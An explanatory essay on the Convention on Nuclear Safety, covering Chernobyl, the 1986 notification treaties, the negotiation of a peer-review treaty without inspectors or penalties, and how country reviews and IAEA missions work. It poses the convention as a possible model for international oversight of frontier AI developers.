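# The Convention on Nuclear Safety as a Model for Governing Frontier AI: National Responsibility and International Peer Review

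## Chernobyl and the question of who answers for reactor safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty under which states account to one another for the safety of their civil nuclear power plants. A diplomatic conference in Vienna adopted it on 17 June 1994, and it took effect on 24 October 1996. Each member state remains responsible for the plants under its jurisdiction. About every three years, it sends the other members a report on how it meets its obligations, and they question it at a meeting. The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties. Its secretariat is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons.

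Governments had resisted binding international rules on reactor safety until April 1986, when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and its fallout drifted across Europe. They still saw safety as a national duty, but the accident persuaded them that they owed one another first a prompt warning and later an account of how they prevent accidents.

### Who runs a plant and who polices it

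Every nuclear power plant has a licence holder, the company or agency that operates it, and a regulator, the national authority that licenses and inspects it. Neither answers to a foreign government. To get a licence, the operator submits an analysis of how the plant could fail and how its design guards against that. If the regulator finds the analysis sound, it grants a licence and sets limits within which the plant must run. Its inspectors check the plant against those terms, and the regulator can change, suspend or revoke the licence if the operator breaks them. States later wrote this licensing system into the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), adding that prime responsibility for safety rests with the licence holder and that the regulator must be separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

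Before 1986, few governments thought anyone should answer internationally for reactor safety. Monica Washington, in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, noted that until the late 1970s few serious safety incidents had any effect across a border, so safety, unlike the misuse of nuclear material for weapons, looked like a domestic matter. Opponents of international standards also argued that the right level of safety depended on a country's economy, industry and legal system, and that reactor designs differed so much that a uniform rule would fit some plants badly. One critic added that states would agree only on the lowest common standard, which might then weaken stricter national regulators. That last point has some force, but heeding it would do nothing to protect people downwind of a reactor in a country with lax regulation.

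The IAEA worked within these limits. According to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, by the former IAEA official David Fischer, the agency's Board of Governors decided in 1974 that a new series of reactor safety codes would be recommendations, not law. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. No significant radiation escaped the plant's containment, but the agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, proposed binding treaties on warning other countries of an accident and on helping one another afterwards. The Board rejected both on the ground that clear guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom repeated that national authorities bear the ultimate responsibility. The IAEA published its guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and those on reporting accidents in January 1985, fifteen months before the Chernobyl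 accident.

### The accident and the late warning

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a graphite core. On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, its operators were testing whether a turbine, spinning down after its steam supply stopped, could power the plant's essential equipment until the diesel generators took over. The reactor's output fell too far, and to raise it they withdrew most of the control rods and switched off safety systems, in breach of their own rules. When the power began to surge, the operators dropped the rods back in, which probably made the surge worse because of a fault in the rods' design. Within seconds the power reached an estimated hundred times its normal level. A steam explosion lifted the reactor's 1,000-tonne cover plate, a second explosion followed, and the graphite caught fire.

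Twenty-eight people died of radiation sickness within three months, and two more died of other injuries at the plant. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. Estimates of the later toll vary widely. Fischer cites a 1996 international conference that calculated about 6,600 eventual fatal cancers among 7.1 million residents of the contaminated territories. Greenpeace attributed 200,000 deaths to the accident for the years 1990 to 2004 alone.

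Soviet officials at first blamed the operators, but weaknesses in the reactor's design had appeared before. RBMK reactors had accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl itself in 1982, and engineers found the fault in the control rods at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. In July 1986, the head of the Soviet investigation told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were potentially dangerous by design, according to the session record published in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). *Chernobyl* (Sakharov Foundation, 2026) recalls that Soviet authorities had also classified information about foreign accidents, even technical information about Three Mile Island. The Soviet Union therefore already had much of the knowledge that might have prevented the accident, but no treaty gave foreign regulators the right to ask about it.

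Sweden learned of the accident from its own instruments. According to *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, radiation began to rise at some of the institute's monitoring stations on Sunday 27 April, but staff started to collect the readings systematically only the next day. At about ten on Monday morning, the institute heard that monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, had sounded the alarm as workers left. (Snihs, an institute official, says in *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (1986) that they were arriving.) The plant's managers suspected their own reactors and sent away everyone they did not need to run them. Then similar readings came in from a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, and from Finland and Denmark.

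Sweden's National Defence Research Institute kept a network of air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests. Shortly after noon its staff analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm, and the mix of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock the Swedes had ruled out all their own reactors and had a shortlist of Soviet sites that included Chernobyl.

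That same day the Politburo decided to prepare a press announcement, according to a session record translated for the National Security Archive. The state news agency Tass issued a few sentences in the evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, reported from Moscow that the statement came only after Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark had reported raised radioactivity, and that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident. The White House had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, and the CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden. A Soviet warning on the 26th would have reached Stockholm before the radioactive cloud.

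### Harm across borders and the weakest link

The amount of fallout in each Swedish district depended largely on whether it rained as the cloud passed. Outdoor radiation around the town of Gävle rose about a hundredfold. Farmers had to keep dairy cows indoors wherever contamination in the grass exceeded the limits. Reindeer herding suffered most in the long run, because reindeer live on lichen and take up a lot of caesium. Many of the reindeer killed in the worst-hit areas contained more than thirty times the caesium level the authorities allowed in food.

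A nuclear reactor is thus a transboundary hazard, an activity in one country whose failure can harm people in others. Some of the people at risk have no say in managing it. Swedes, for example, could not license, inspect or close Chernobyl. Their own government had hardly planned for an accident abroad. Apart from one national task force, Sweden's standing emergency organisation dealt only with accidents in the Swedish nuclear industry, and only in the five of 24 counties that had a major nuclear installation.

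The physical harm abroad was modest on average. A United Nations scientific committee, whose figures Fischer reports, calculated that the highest average dose in any European region outside the Soviet Union would be 1.2 millisieverts over seventy years. People receive about twice that from natural sources every year. Much of the harm to other countries came from discarded food, disrupted farming and a collapse of public trust in nuclear power.

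The loss of trust spread to countries whose own plants were not at fault. As Washington observed, Western regulators would never have licensed a reactor of the Chernobyl type. The Netherlands nevertheless dropped its plans for two new reactors, and Austria, Denmark and Ireland renounced nuclear power entirely. Writers on shared risks call the least careful participant the weakest link, because its failure can harm all the others however careful they are. A strict regulator can keep its own country's reactors safe, but it cannot protect the country from fallout from a badly run plant a thousand kilometres away, or from the damage that plant does to the whole industry's reputation. India told a United Nations conference in 1987 that a nuclear incident anywhere could have global repercussions. On that view, every government has an interest in the quality of every other government's regulator,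 and the later Convention depends on governments acting on that interest.

### The two treaties of 1986

In May and June 1986, the IAEA's Board approved the preparation of two treaties that were in substance the ones it had refused after Three Mile Island. Experts drafted them in July and August, and a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted both by 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fifty-one countries signed within hours.

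One of them, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law), deals with warning. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and the countries at risk either directly or through the agency, what happened, when and where. It must then supply the data neighbours need to protect their people, including the assumed cause, the composition and height of the release, the weather and monitoring results. Each party keeps a contact point open around the clock. Under these rules, the Soviet Union would have had to start giving Sweden information on the Saturday, including most of what the Swedes worked out for themselves two days later.

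The duty to notify has weaknesses. In practice, the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether a release could matter abroad, and a state may declare on joining that it does not accept arbitration or the International Court of Justice for disputes. Membership is still wide. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, in *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

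Under the companion treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), members tell the agency what assistance they could offer in an emergency, and a state facing one can request it. Brazil made the first request in 1987.

Both treaties apply once prevention has failed or is about to. The notification treaty has 17 articles, and none of them obliges a state to design, license or inspect a reactor in any particular way. Prevention appears only in the preamble, where the signatories note that states have taken and are taking comprehensive measures to keep nuclear activities safe, although the Politburo had heard a rather different account in July. At the same special session, the member states accepted treaties on warning and assistance but agreed by consensus that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities.

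### Safety advice and safeguards inspections

IAEA inspectors apply safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks do not cover reactor safety, so a plant can pass them even if its control rods are faulty. Safeguards rest mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept them on all their nuclear activities. Inspectors visit a facility, compare its records with the material actually there, and monitor surveillance equipment that the agency has installed. The IAEA (2025) counted more than 3,000 such inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

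The agency advises on safety. It publishes standards and sends foreign experts to plants and regulators, usually at the host country's request. The experts' findings are recommendations. If they find a glaring deficiency, the agency can't order the plant to close, but it writes to the government and urges it to fix the problem.

The IAEA's founding Statute had gone further, allowing the agency to require safety measures in projects it assisted and to send inspectors to check that operators observed them. The Board separated this function from safeguards inspection in 1959 and 1960, and authorised up to two safety inspections a year of an assisted operation. The agency never formally appointed a safety inspector. In 1976 the Board replaced routine safety inspections with advisory missions that need the state's agreement, and Washington (1997) found that no uninvited safety inspection had ever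 taken place. Even if fully used, this power would not have covered Chernobyl, which was not an IAEA project. Still, governments had the legal beginnings of a safety inspectorate and let them lapse. Anyone who wants "an IAEA" for another technology therefore has to specify whether they mean its inspection role or its advisory role, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety belongs with the latter.

### The question for frontier AI

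A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A few states have legal authority over these companies, while people in almost every country use their systems or depend on computer networks that those systems can reach. If a failure at one developer can harm people abroad, other countries are in roughly the same position as Sweden in 1986, relying on a foreign government to supervise something they cannot inspect themselves. States addressed this problem for nuclear reactors by leaving responsibility with each national government and agreeing to question one another about how they carry it out. Has that made nuclear plants safer, and would the same approach work for frontier AI developers?

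## Negotiating a treaty without inspectors or penalties, 1991 to 1996

After 1986, governments had binding rules for reporting nuclear accidents but not for preventing them. In 1990 the member states of the European Community asked the IAEA to hold a conference on reactor safety, partly to give the agency something to contribute to the 1992 United Nations environment summit in Rio de Janeiro. At the conference in September 1991, the German minister Klaus Töpfer proposed a convention that would turn the basic principles of reactor safety into obligations every country would have to answer for. The delegates called for an "integrated international approach" to safety, but added that national authorities should do most of the enforcement. Later that month the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency's head, Hans Blix, to outline a treaty.

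The Soviet bloc was collapsing, and several of its successor states depended on ageing reactors. According to *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, supporters of the treaty particularly hoped to attract countries whose Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features.

### Two camps

Odette Jankowitsch, an IAEA lawyer and secretary to the drafting group, described the negotiations in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 54* (1994). A first group of 36 experts met in December 1991 and advised that the treaty should contain general principles and procedures, not technical details. They worked from the IAEA's draft *Safety Fundamentals*, a statement of principles that already had wide international support. A larger group, open to every IAEA member, then met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 under Zig Domaratzki,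 a Canadian regulator.

The IAEA's staff had first suggested a main agreement with separate protocols for different nuclear activities. Countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, liked this idea. They wanted the treaty to cover research reactors and radioactive waste as well as power plants, and to contain detailed standards. Some also wanted a form of mandatory international control. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted a single document that covered only power plants and set out broad principles, and the final treaty took this form. In exchange, the preamble commits the parties to begin work on a waste treaty once the principles for one are agreed.

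It is hard to judge how close states came to accepting compulsory inspection. A month before the final conference, Carlton Stoiber, a member of the US delegation, reported to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator (Stoiber 1994, *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*). This is consistent with Jankowitsch's account if the countries that asked for mandatory control wanted less than a foreign regulator with the power to license and close plants.

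The countries with reactors also had the stronger bargaining position. Only about thirty states had operating plants. The final conference, attended by 84 countries, could decide the text by a two-thirds majority, so the states without reactors could in principle have outvoted those with them. But a reactor safety treaty would achieve little without the states that have reactors, and the United States warned in its instructions to its delegates that it might have to reconsider taking part if states without reactors used their votes to reopen settled compromises.

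### What "incentive convention" means

The experts still needed a way to check whether states were keeping their promises, and it had to respect the principle that safety is a national responsibility. Some governments worried they would be "automatically in violation" as soon as they signed. Detailed standards would have made that almost certain for a country with old reactors and a weak regulator.

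In Jankowitsch's account, the winning argument was that the "enlightened self-interest" of states would do more for safety than any outside control international law could devise. Governments with reactors would form a peer group, and its regular meetings would put pressure on members that fell behind. At their second meeting, in October 1992, the experts agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character", as Jankowitsch and Flakus recorded in *International convention on nuclear safety* (1994).

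An incentive convention is a treaty that relies on reporting, peer pressure and shared interest instead of inspection and penalties. The preamble uses the phrase without defining it. Jankowitsch explained that "incentive" meant something like encouragement or emulation, not a material incentive.

Several developing countries wanted a material incentive. Brazil, China, Cuba, India and Pakistan jointly proposed a provision on technical cooperation, and Pakistan called for "unhindered access to nuclear safety technology" throughout a plant's life. The US delegation had instructions to oppose any such duty because it would interfere in the affairs of private companies and could dictate how Congress spent money. Western governments also feared that they would have to help countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As a compromise, the treaty lists technical cooperation, "where appropriate",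 among its objectives. It does not require any party to pay for another's repairs, a serious gap in a treaty meant for countries that could not easily afford them.

The IAEA's role shrank during the talks. In May 1992 the experts expected the agency to provide technical expertise to the meetings of the parties. Under the final Article 28, it organises the meetings and passes on documents, and it can do more only if the parties ask by consensus. Shortly before the final conference, American officials heard that the agency might ask to check every country's report for completeness and consistency, and they instructed their delegates to object.

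### Which plants the treaty covers, and when they must close

Articles 2 and 3 apply the treaty to every "land-based civil nuclear power plant" under a party's jurisdiction, along with related fuel and waste facilities on the same site, so a government cannot choose to leave a plant out. The treaty stops applying to a plant once its fuel has been safely removed from the reactor and the national regulator has agreed to a plan for dismantling it. The treaty does not cover research reactors, ship reactors, military reactors or separate fuel factories. India said it would propose including military installations. Finland wanted states to declare voluntarily that they would follow the same principles at all their installations, civil and military, and argued that reluctance to do so would indicate a poor safety culture. The United States and Canada formally protested to the Finnish government,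 and the treaty's scope did not change.

Article 6 comes closest to addressing the problem of dangerous old reactors. Each party must review the safety of its existing plants as soon as possible and ensure that "all reasonably practicable improvements" are made urgently where needed. If a plant cannot be brought up to the required level, plans "should" be implemented to shut it down as soon as practically possible. In timing the shutdown, the country may consider its energy needs, the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic effects.

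The review and the improvements are therefore binding, but each government judges which improvements are practicable and how long it can wait to close a plant. Washington reported that the negotiators softened the closure clause for states that said they could not afford to shut reactors without compensation. The clause says "should" rather than "shall", but the US State Department told the Senate in 1995 that a party "must" implement plans to shut a plant that cannot be upgraded. Armenia had closed its Medzamor plant after an earthquake and reopened it in the 1990s because it was desperately short of energy. A government in that position could cite Article 6 to defend keeping a reactor running.

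### Regulators and licence holders

Articles 7 and 8 contain some of the convention's firmest obligations. Every party must have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff to license and inspect its plants and enforce its rules, so a country without one would plainly be in breach.

A breach of the rule on independence is harder to establish. A party must take "appropriate steps" to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8 does not require the two to be in different ministries or specify who may appoint or dismiss the regulator's head, so each government decides how much separation is effective. The IAEA had a similar problem, since it both promoted nuclear energy and advised on safety. Washington noted that the agency split its combined energy and safety department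 in two around the beginning of 1996.

Under Article 9, a party must ensure that prime responsibility for a plant's safety rests with the licence holder. The drafters had some difficulty with this because *Safety Fundamentals* described the relationship between a national regulator and a company, while a treaty binds states. They made each state responsible for putting the duty on the operator through its own law and for taking appropriate steps to see that the operator meets it. The operator itself has no duty to foreign governments, and each state decides how to divide liability and how to supervise or punish the company.

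Much of the technical content also requires only "appropriate steps". Article 18, for example, calls for several reliable layers of protection against a release of radioactive material but sets no numerical standard for their reliability. Some parties later tried to tighten this article. The preamble describes the treaty as a commitment to fundamental principles and mentions international safety guidelines only as a source of guidance, so a state can comply without adopting any IAEA standard. The international lawyer Paul Szasz, whom Washington quotes, expected that such a state would have to explain to the other parties how its own standards protected people equally well. This was a reasonable expectation of the reviews, but no article requires such an explanation.

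### What neighbours can ask for

Article 17 requires each party to have procedures for assessing how a site could affect a plant's safety and how the plant could affect people and the environment. Each party must also have procedures for consulting other parties "in the vicinity" of a proposed plant if an accident is likely to affect them, and for giving them, on request, the information they need to make their own assessment.

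The neighbour gains a right to be consulted and informed but no veto. The government planning the plant has the first say on which countries are near enough to count and what information is necessary. The Czech Republic proposed replacing "necessary information" with the results of the host's own evaluations, which would have been harder to withhold, but the treaty kept the vaguer wording. The duty to consult applies only to proposed plants. For plants already running, Article 16 entitles nearby states to information for emergency planning. Chernobyl was about 250 miles from the nearest foreign border in 1986, according to Washington, so it is doubtful that Sweden would have counted as "in the vicinity" under either article.

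### Reports, secrecy and disagreements

Article 5 obliges every party to report to all the others, before each Review Meeting, on the measures it has taken to implement each obligation. Under Articles 20 to 25, the parties must meet at least every three years, every party must attend, and each must have a reasonable opportunity to discuss the others' reports and ask for clarification. A majority of parties can call an extraordinary meeting, for instance if a reactor in a neighbouring country causes alarm.

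A government that failed to report or attend the meetings would therefore break the treaty, but these articles do not require it to act on the criticism it hears. The parties cannot order improvements, and there is no procedure for ruling that a member is in breach. The parties must publish a summary of each meeting, but they adopt it by consensus, so a country can block a conclusion it dislikes.

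The treaty does not contain the words "peer review", and the negotiators left the review procedure to rules that the parties would adopt later, also by consensus. Mexico, Brazil, Cuba and Argentina warned that their parliaments might be slow to ratify the treaty without more detail, and Israel argued that the treaty would not be ready for signature until it described the reports and the review process. The United States and Brazil worked with about thirty diplomatic missions on a short statement of principles to accompany the treaty. Under these principles, each state was to show how it met every obligation or, where it could not, what it was doing or planning to do. Governments that feared being in breach as soon as they signed could therefore admit a shortcoming without facing a formal accusation. The costs remained unclear for years, and Washington cites estimates of what the first review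 would cost the IAEA that ranged from $10,800 to $10.3 million.

The treaty protects secrecy more firmly than openness. Article 27 preserves each state's right under its own law to withhold personal, commercial and security information. Other parties must keep confidential whatever a state shares and identifies as protected, and the debates on the reports are always confidential. The IAEA's guide to the treaty, *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* (2024), justifies keeping the debates confidential as a way to keep discussion open and frank. That is plausible, since a regulator may admit more to fellow experts than to the press. But it also prevents citizens from hearing what foreign experts think of their local plant and using those views to put pressure on their own government.

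If parties disagree over what the treaty means, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting "with a view to resolving the disagreement". It does not require them to reach a resolution, and the treaty provides for neither arbitration nor referral to the International Court of Justice. In this respect it is weaker than the 1986 notification treaty, which provides for both unless a state opts out.

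### How many states had to join

When the experts finished their draft, they still disagreed only on how many ratifications the treaty would need to take effect. They had provisionally agreed on twenty, including fifteen from states with a nuclear installation. Heltemes (1994), in *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting Seven on an International Nuclear Convention*, explained why his American delegation wanted twenty states with operating plants, about two-thirds of all such states. The delegation wanted to ensure that some former Soviet or developing countries joined before the treaty took effect, and that nobody paid for meetings that the most important countries did not attend.

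The experts' draft broadened the definition of a reactor state by no longer requiring a plant to be operating. It would have included Romania, Cuba and the Philippines, which had plants under construction, and Italy and Armenia, whose plants were shut.

The conference decided that the treaty would take effect after 22 ratifications, including seventeen from states with at least one reactor that had "achieved criticality", or sustained a nuclear chain reaction. Reactors that had since closed counted, but those that had never started did not. By Jankowitsch's count, seventeen was about half the number of states with operating plants. The notification treaty had needed only three states to take effect.

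The rule ensured that the treaty would begin with a substantial group of countries that had plants to discuss. Western Europe, North America and Japan together had fewer than seventeen countries with reactors, so they could not bring it into force alone. But the treaty could still start without the countries of most concern, because South Korea, Argentina and South Africa could have made up the difference without any former Soviet state. The rule also delayed the start. The notification treaty took effect a month after it opened for signature in 1986, whereas the safety treaty opened in September 1994 and had 57 signatures but only three ratifications by the following April. When it took effect in October 1996, the US government counted 27 ratifications.

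### The case for and against the soft design

In March 1994 the US senator Bob Graham introduced a resolution calling for a much stricter treaty. He wanted effective safety standards for the design, construction and operation of both existing and new plants, and a ban on exporting nuclear power technology to countries that refused to abide by the convention. This would have given governments standards to apply and a reason to care about the result, because a country that needed foreign fuel or equipment would have had something to lose by staying out.

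Stoiber replied that detailed rules would intrude on governments' right to regulate their own industries, and that the treaty's purpose was to help countries reach an acceptable level of safety, not necessarily to punish them for falling short. More persuasively, he argued that governments with weak safety systems had to be able to accept the text, because their plants worried everyone else. A strict treaty among countries with good regulators would have left those plants out. The State Department added that membership would give political support to new regulators in countries with older Soviet-designed reactors, where Western governments were already paying for safety assistance.

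The same breadth gave critics their best evidence. Heltemes told his colleagues that American reactors and regulators already met every obligation in the draft, and that the treaty would require no change in regulations, plant design or operation. This may partly reflect high American standards, but it also suggests that a country could satisfy much of the text with an ordinary system of nuclear regulation, however well or badly its inspectors did their work.

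Peer pressure was supposed to make up for the treaty's lack of inspectors and penalties. Washington compared the reviews with those in science and medicine, where researchers who present poor data may lose their colleagues' respect and with it grants and promotions. But the treaty gives governments nothing similar to withhold from one another, which weakens the comparison. Graham's export ban would have been such a sanction. Washington nevertheless expected states that had to account for themselves every three years to gradually adopt the IAEA's standards. That depended on how hard the parties would question one another, and the negotiators had left nearly all the rules for this questioning to the parties' first meetings.

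## How a review works, on paper and on site

After the treaty took effect, the parties adopted rules for questioning one another, which they have revised several times. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), they chose at their first Review Meeting, in 1999, to divide the countries into small groups that each review their members' reports in full. The alternative was one group per subject, with a delegate from every country in each. Small groups let a country send fewer experts, and they can look at each country's safety system as a whole. The drawback is that different groups judge different countries, so two countries with the same weakness may receive different findings.

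Switzerland is a convenient example because its regulator published both the report it submitted and the review's result. The country has four operating reactors at three sites, and its most recent review ended in April 2026.

### Forming the groups

On 5 September 2024, about nineteen months before the Review Meeting, the parties met to form seven Country Groups, whose members review one another's reports. The rules for this cycle are in the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), the Chinese edition of the revised guidelines. The parties fall into four categories by the size of their nuclear programmes, and a random draw spreads each category across the groups. If three of the seven largest programmes are drawn into the same group, the parties draw again.

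Switzerland was in Group 5 with China, the United States, South Africa and Mexico, which all have nuclear plants, and nine countries that have none, including Estonia, Jordan and Niger. Each group has a chair, a vice-chair, a coordinator who sorts the questions, and a rapporteur who drafts the findings. Under the guidelines, a rapporteur should be tactful and willing to work long hours. No officer may serve in their own country's group.

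### Reports, questions and answers

Each party had to submit its National Report by 1 September 2025, the first deadline in the review. The regulator normally writes the report, with help from the licence holders. Countries without nuclear plants can send a short report, mainly on their laws, their regulator and their emergency planning, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). The Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI) wrote Switzerland's report, *10th national report CNS Switzerland* (2025), so the authority that supervises the plants also described how well it supervises them. Under the guidelines, the report is explicitly a self-assessment.

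Until 15 December 2025, any party could send written questions to any other through a secure website. Switzerland asked 107 questions and received 101, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026). It answered all 101 by the deadline of 16 March 2026. The coordinator meanwhile grouped the questions by treaty article and picked out the main themes for discussion.

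A written question also gives a country from another group the right to speak, rather than only watch, when the group discusses that report. Many countries send no written questions. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) lists the parties that sent none, including eight of Switzerland's thirteen fellow members in Group 5. One of the eight, Mexico, has a nuclear plant. The 101 questions to Switzerland must therefore have come from the other five members or from outside the group.

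Two weeks before the meeting, the rapporteur posts a draft Country Review Report based on the National Report, the questions and any comments from the parties. Members may comment on the draft.

### The week in Vienna

The groups met on five days in April 2026. Twelve of Group 5's fourteen members attended, so each country had less than half a day on average. The regulator leads a country's delegation and can bring plant operators. ENSI described how it had dealt with significant events at Swiss plants. The operator of the Leibstadt plant explained how robots and drones now inspect areas that staff can normally enter only when the reactor is shut down. The operator also suggested that 3D printing could partly solve the problem of finding spare parts for an ageing plant.

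After its presentation, a delegation goes through the written questions and takes more from the floor. The group then settles the Country Review Report by consensus. Only the group's members take part in that decision, including the country under review, so it can refuse to agree to a finding it dislikes. It may not be able to hide the dispute, because the rapporteur later reports points of both agreement and disagreement to a session of all the parties. The country may reply there, and other governments may comment.

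### Four kinds of finding

A Country Group can record four kinds of finding about a country:

- A Good Practice is a new or revised practice, policy or programme that contributes significantly to nuclear safety. At least one country has tried and proven it, few others have adopted it, and countries with similar programmes could use it.
- An Area of Good Performance is something worth commending that the country has carried out effectively. It must be a significant accomplishment for that country, though others may have done it before.
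- A Challenge is a difficult issue that may take more than day-to-day work, or a weakness the country needs to remedy.
- A Suggestion is an area for improvement, meaning an action the country needs to take to carry out its treaty obligations better.

None of these amounts to a finding that a country has broken the treaty.

Group 5 gave Switzerland four Areas of Good Performance, one Challenge, and no Good Practices or Suggestions. It commended the country for volunteering for a European Union review of fire protection, for its prompt dismantling of the closed Mühleberg plant, for ENSI's framework for regulating low-hazard facilities, and for keeping its analyses of natural hazards up to date. The Challenge was to establish a national strategy for maintaining nuclear expertise.

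This Challenge replaced one from 2023, in which the reviewers recorded that Switzerland was short of qualified staff, partly because its ban on new plants made it harder to maintain expertise. ENSI has added the equivalent of 20 full-time employees since 2022. A Swiss study found little risk of losing expertise in the next five to ten years, but recommended national strategies for the longer term. Group 5 closed the 2023 Challenge and called for such a strategy in the new one.

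The foreign experts took up a recommendation that the Swiss had already made to themselves. This is common, since according to the guidelines the country under review often identifies its own Challenges. Taking up the recommendation may still help, because the Swiss government had left the problem mainly to the industry and will now have to explain to other governments what it has done about a national strategy.

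These results are a poor basis for ranking countries. In the same year, a different group gave Sweden one Suggestion and two Challenges, one of which was also about a national strategy for expertise (Convention on Nuclear Safety, *Country Review Report for Sweden*, 2026). The British regulator, ONR (2026), reported five Good Practices for the United Kingdom. The parties had introduced checklists to award Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance more consistently, but they still noticed that methods and outcomes differed between groups. The categories also overlap. Switzerland's Challenge is to take a specific action, which seems closer to the definition of a Suggestion.

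The group's formal conclusions on compliance were that Switzerland had submitted its report on time, attended the meeting, given a presentation and answered questions. The group noted the improvements that Switzerland described at its plants but did not rule on whether the plants met the treaty's requirements for design and operation. Marc Kenzelmann, ENSI's director general, said the findings demonstrated that Switzerland still had a high level of safety by international comparison, according to ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026). That may well be true, but the group did not establish it.

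### What the public sees, and what happens to an ignored finding

The debates are confidential. The Country Review Reports are marked "Restricted" and available to all parties on the secure website, though a country can publish its own, as Switzerland and Sweden did. The IAEA publishes each National Report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects. Journalists can watch the opening session and the adoption of the Summary Report. Under the guidelines, the Summary Report describes shared concerns without naming the countries they apply to, but it does name countries that failed to submit a report or attend. Swiss citizens could have learned from the Summary Report that countries in general worry about losing expertise, but they know about Switzerland's own Challenge because ENSI published it.

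A country's next National Report should explain what it has done about earlier Challenges and Suggestions, and its next Country Group records whether each is closed. Most members of that group will probably be new to the case, because the parties draw new groups for each meeting. If the country has done nothing, the group can question it more sharply and repeat the finding, and the rapporteur can report this to all the parties. The guidelines provide no further step, such as a fine or a compulsory visit. If Switzerland has no national strategy by the next Review Meeting, in April 2029, it can expect another Challenge.

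### Missions to regulators

A Country Group never visits a plant. Experts visit plants during on-site missions. The Convention does not require these missions, but governments report the results in their National Reports.

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines a country's regulator and the laws behind it. The government formally requests a review, usually two to three years ahead, though the IAEA can suggest that it do so. The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards, which usually takes more than nine months, and sends the result to the reviewers two months before they arrive. The IAEA puts together a team of 12 to 21 people from its own staff and experienced regulators from other countries, and consults the host to avoid conflicts of interest.

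The team spends 9 to 15 days reading documents, interviewing officials and visiting plants and other facilities. It can also watch the country's own inspectors at work, according to the IAEA's description of the service. A 2010 mission to the United States brought 20 experts for two weeks and included visits to the Limerick and Salem nuclear plants, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Countries also open their regulators to experts from rival powers. A team that recently visited China included members from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

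The team issues recommendations where the host country falls short of the IAEA's safety requirements, and suggestions for less essential improvements. The host checks the draft for factual errors and receives the final report. The host decides whether to publish the report, though the IAEA encourages it to do so.

Switzerland hosted a mission in 2021. The team made seven recommendations, five to the government and two to ENSI, and thirteen suggestions, nearly all to ENSI. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes mission to assess Swiss nuclear safety* reports that the team's leader, Petteri Tiippana of the Finnish regulator, said Switzerland's main national challenge was to maintain and build expertise as it phased out nuclear power. The team raised this issue two years before the Country Group made it a Challenge.

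Countries act on most of what these teams recommend, at least when they invite the teams back. The IAEA suggests a follow-up visit two to four years after the first, again at the country's request. Follow-up teams between 2018 and 2022 looked at 669 recommendations and suggestions and found that the host countries had dealt with just under 85 per cent. The rate for individual countries ranged from 50 to 98 per cent. These figures probably make the reviews look more effective than they are, because a government that has done little has less reason to ask for a follow-up. Many of the unresolved findings concerned new laws or the regulator's funding and staffing, which a regulator usually can't secure without its government's help.

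### Missions to plants

The IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) look at how staff run a nuclear plant. The host country requests the mission and agrees its scope with the agency in advance. Two IAEA staff members lead up to 16 outside experts, mostly from nuclear plants in other countries. The experts need at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, and no national of the host country may take part, according to the IAEA's *How to OSART* (2023).

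The experts read procedures and operating records, interview staff and spend much of their time watching people work. They can see, for instance, whether maintenance workers follow the written instructions and whether supervisors notice when they don't. Each evening the experts compare what they have seen. Every recommendation and suggestion must refer to a specific requirement in the IAEA's standards.

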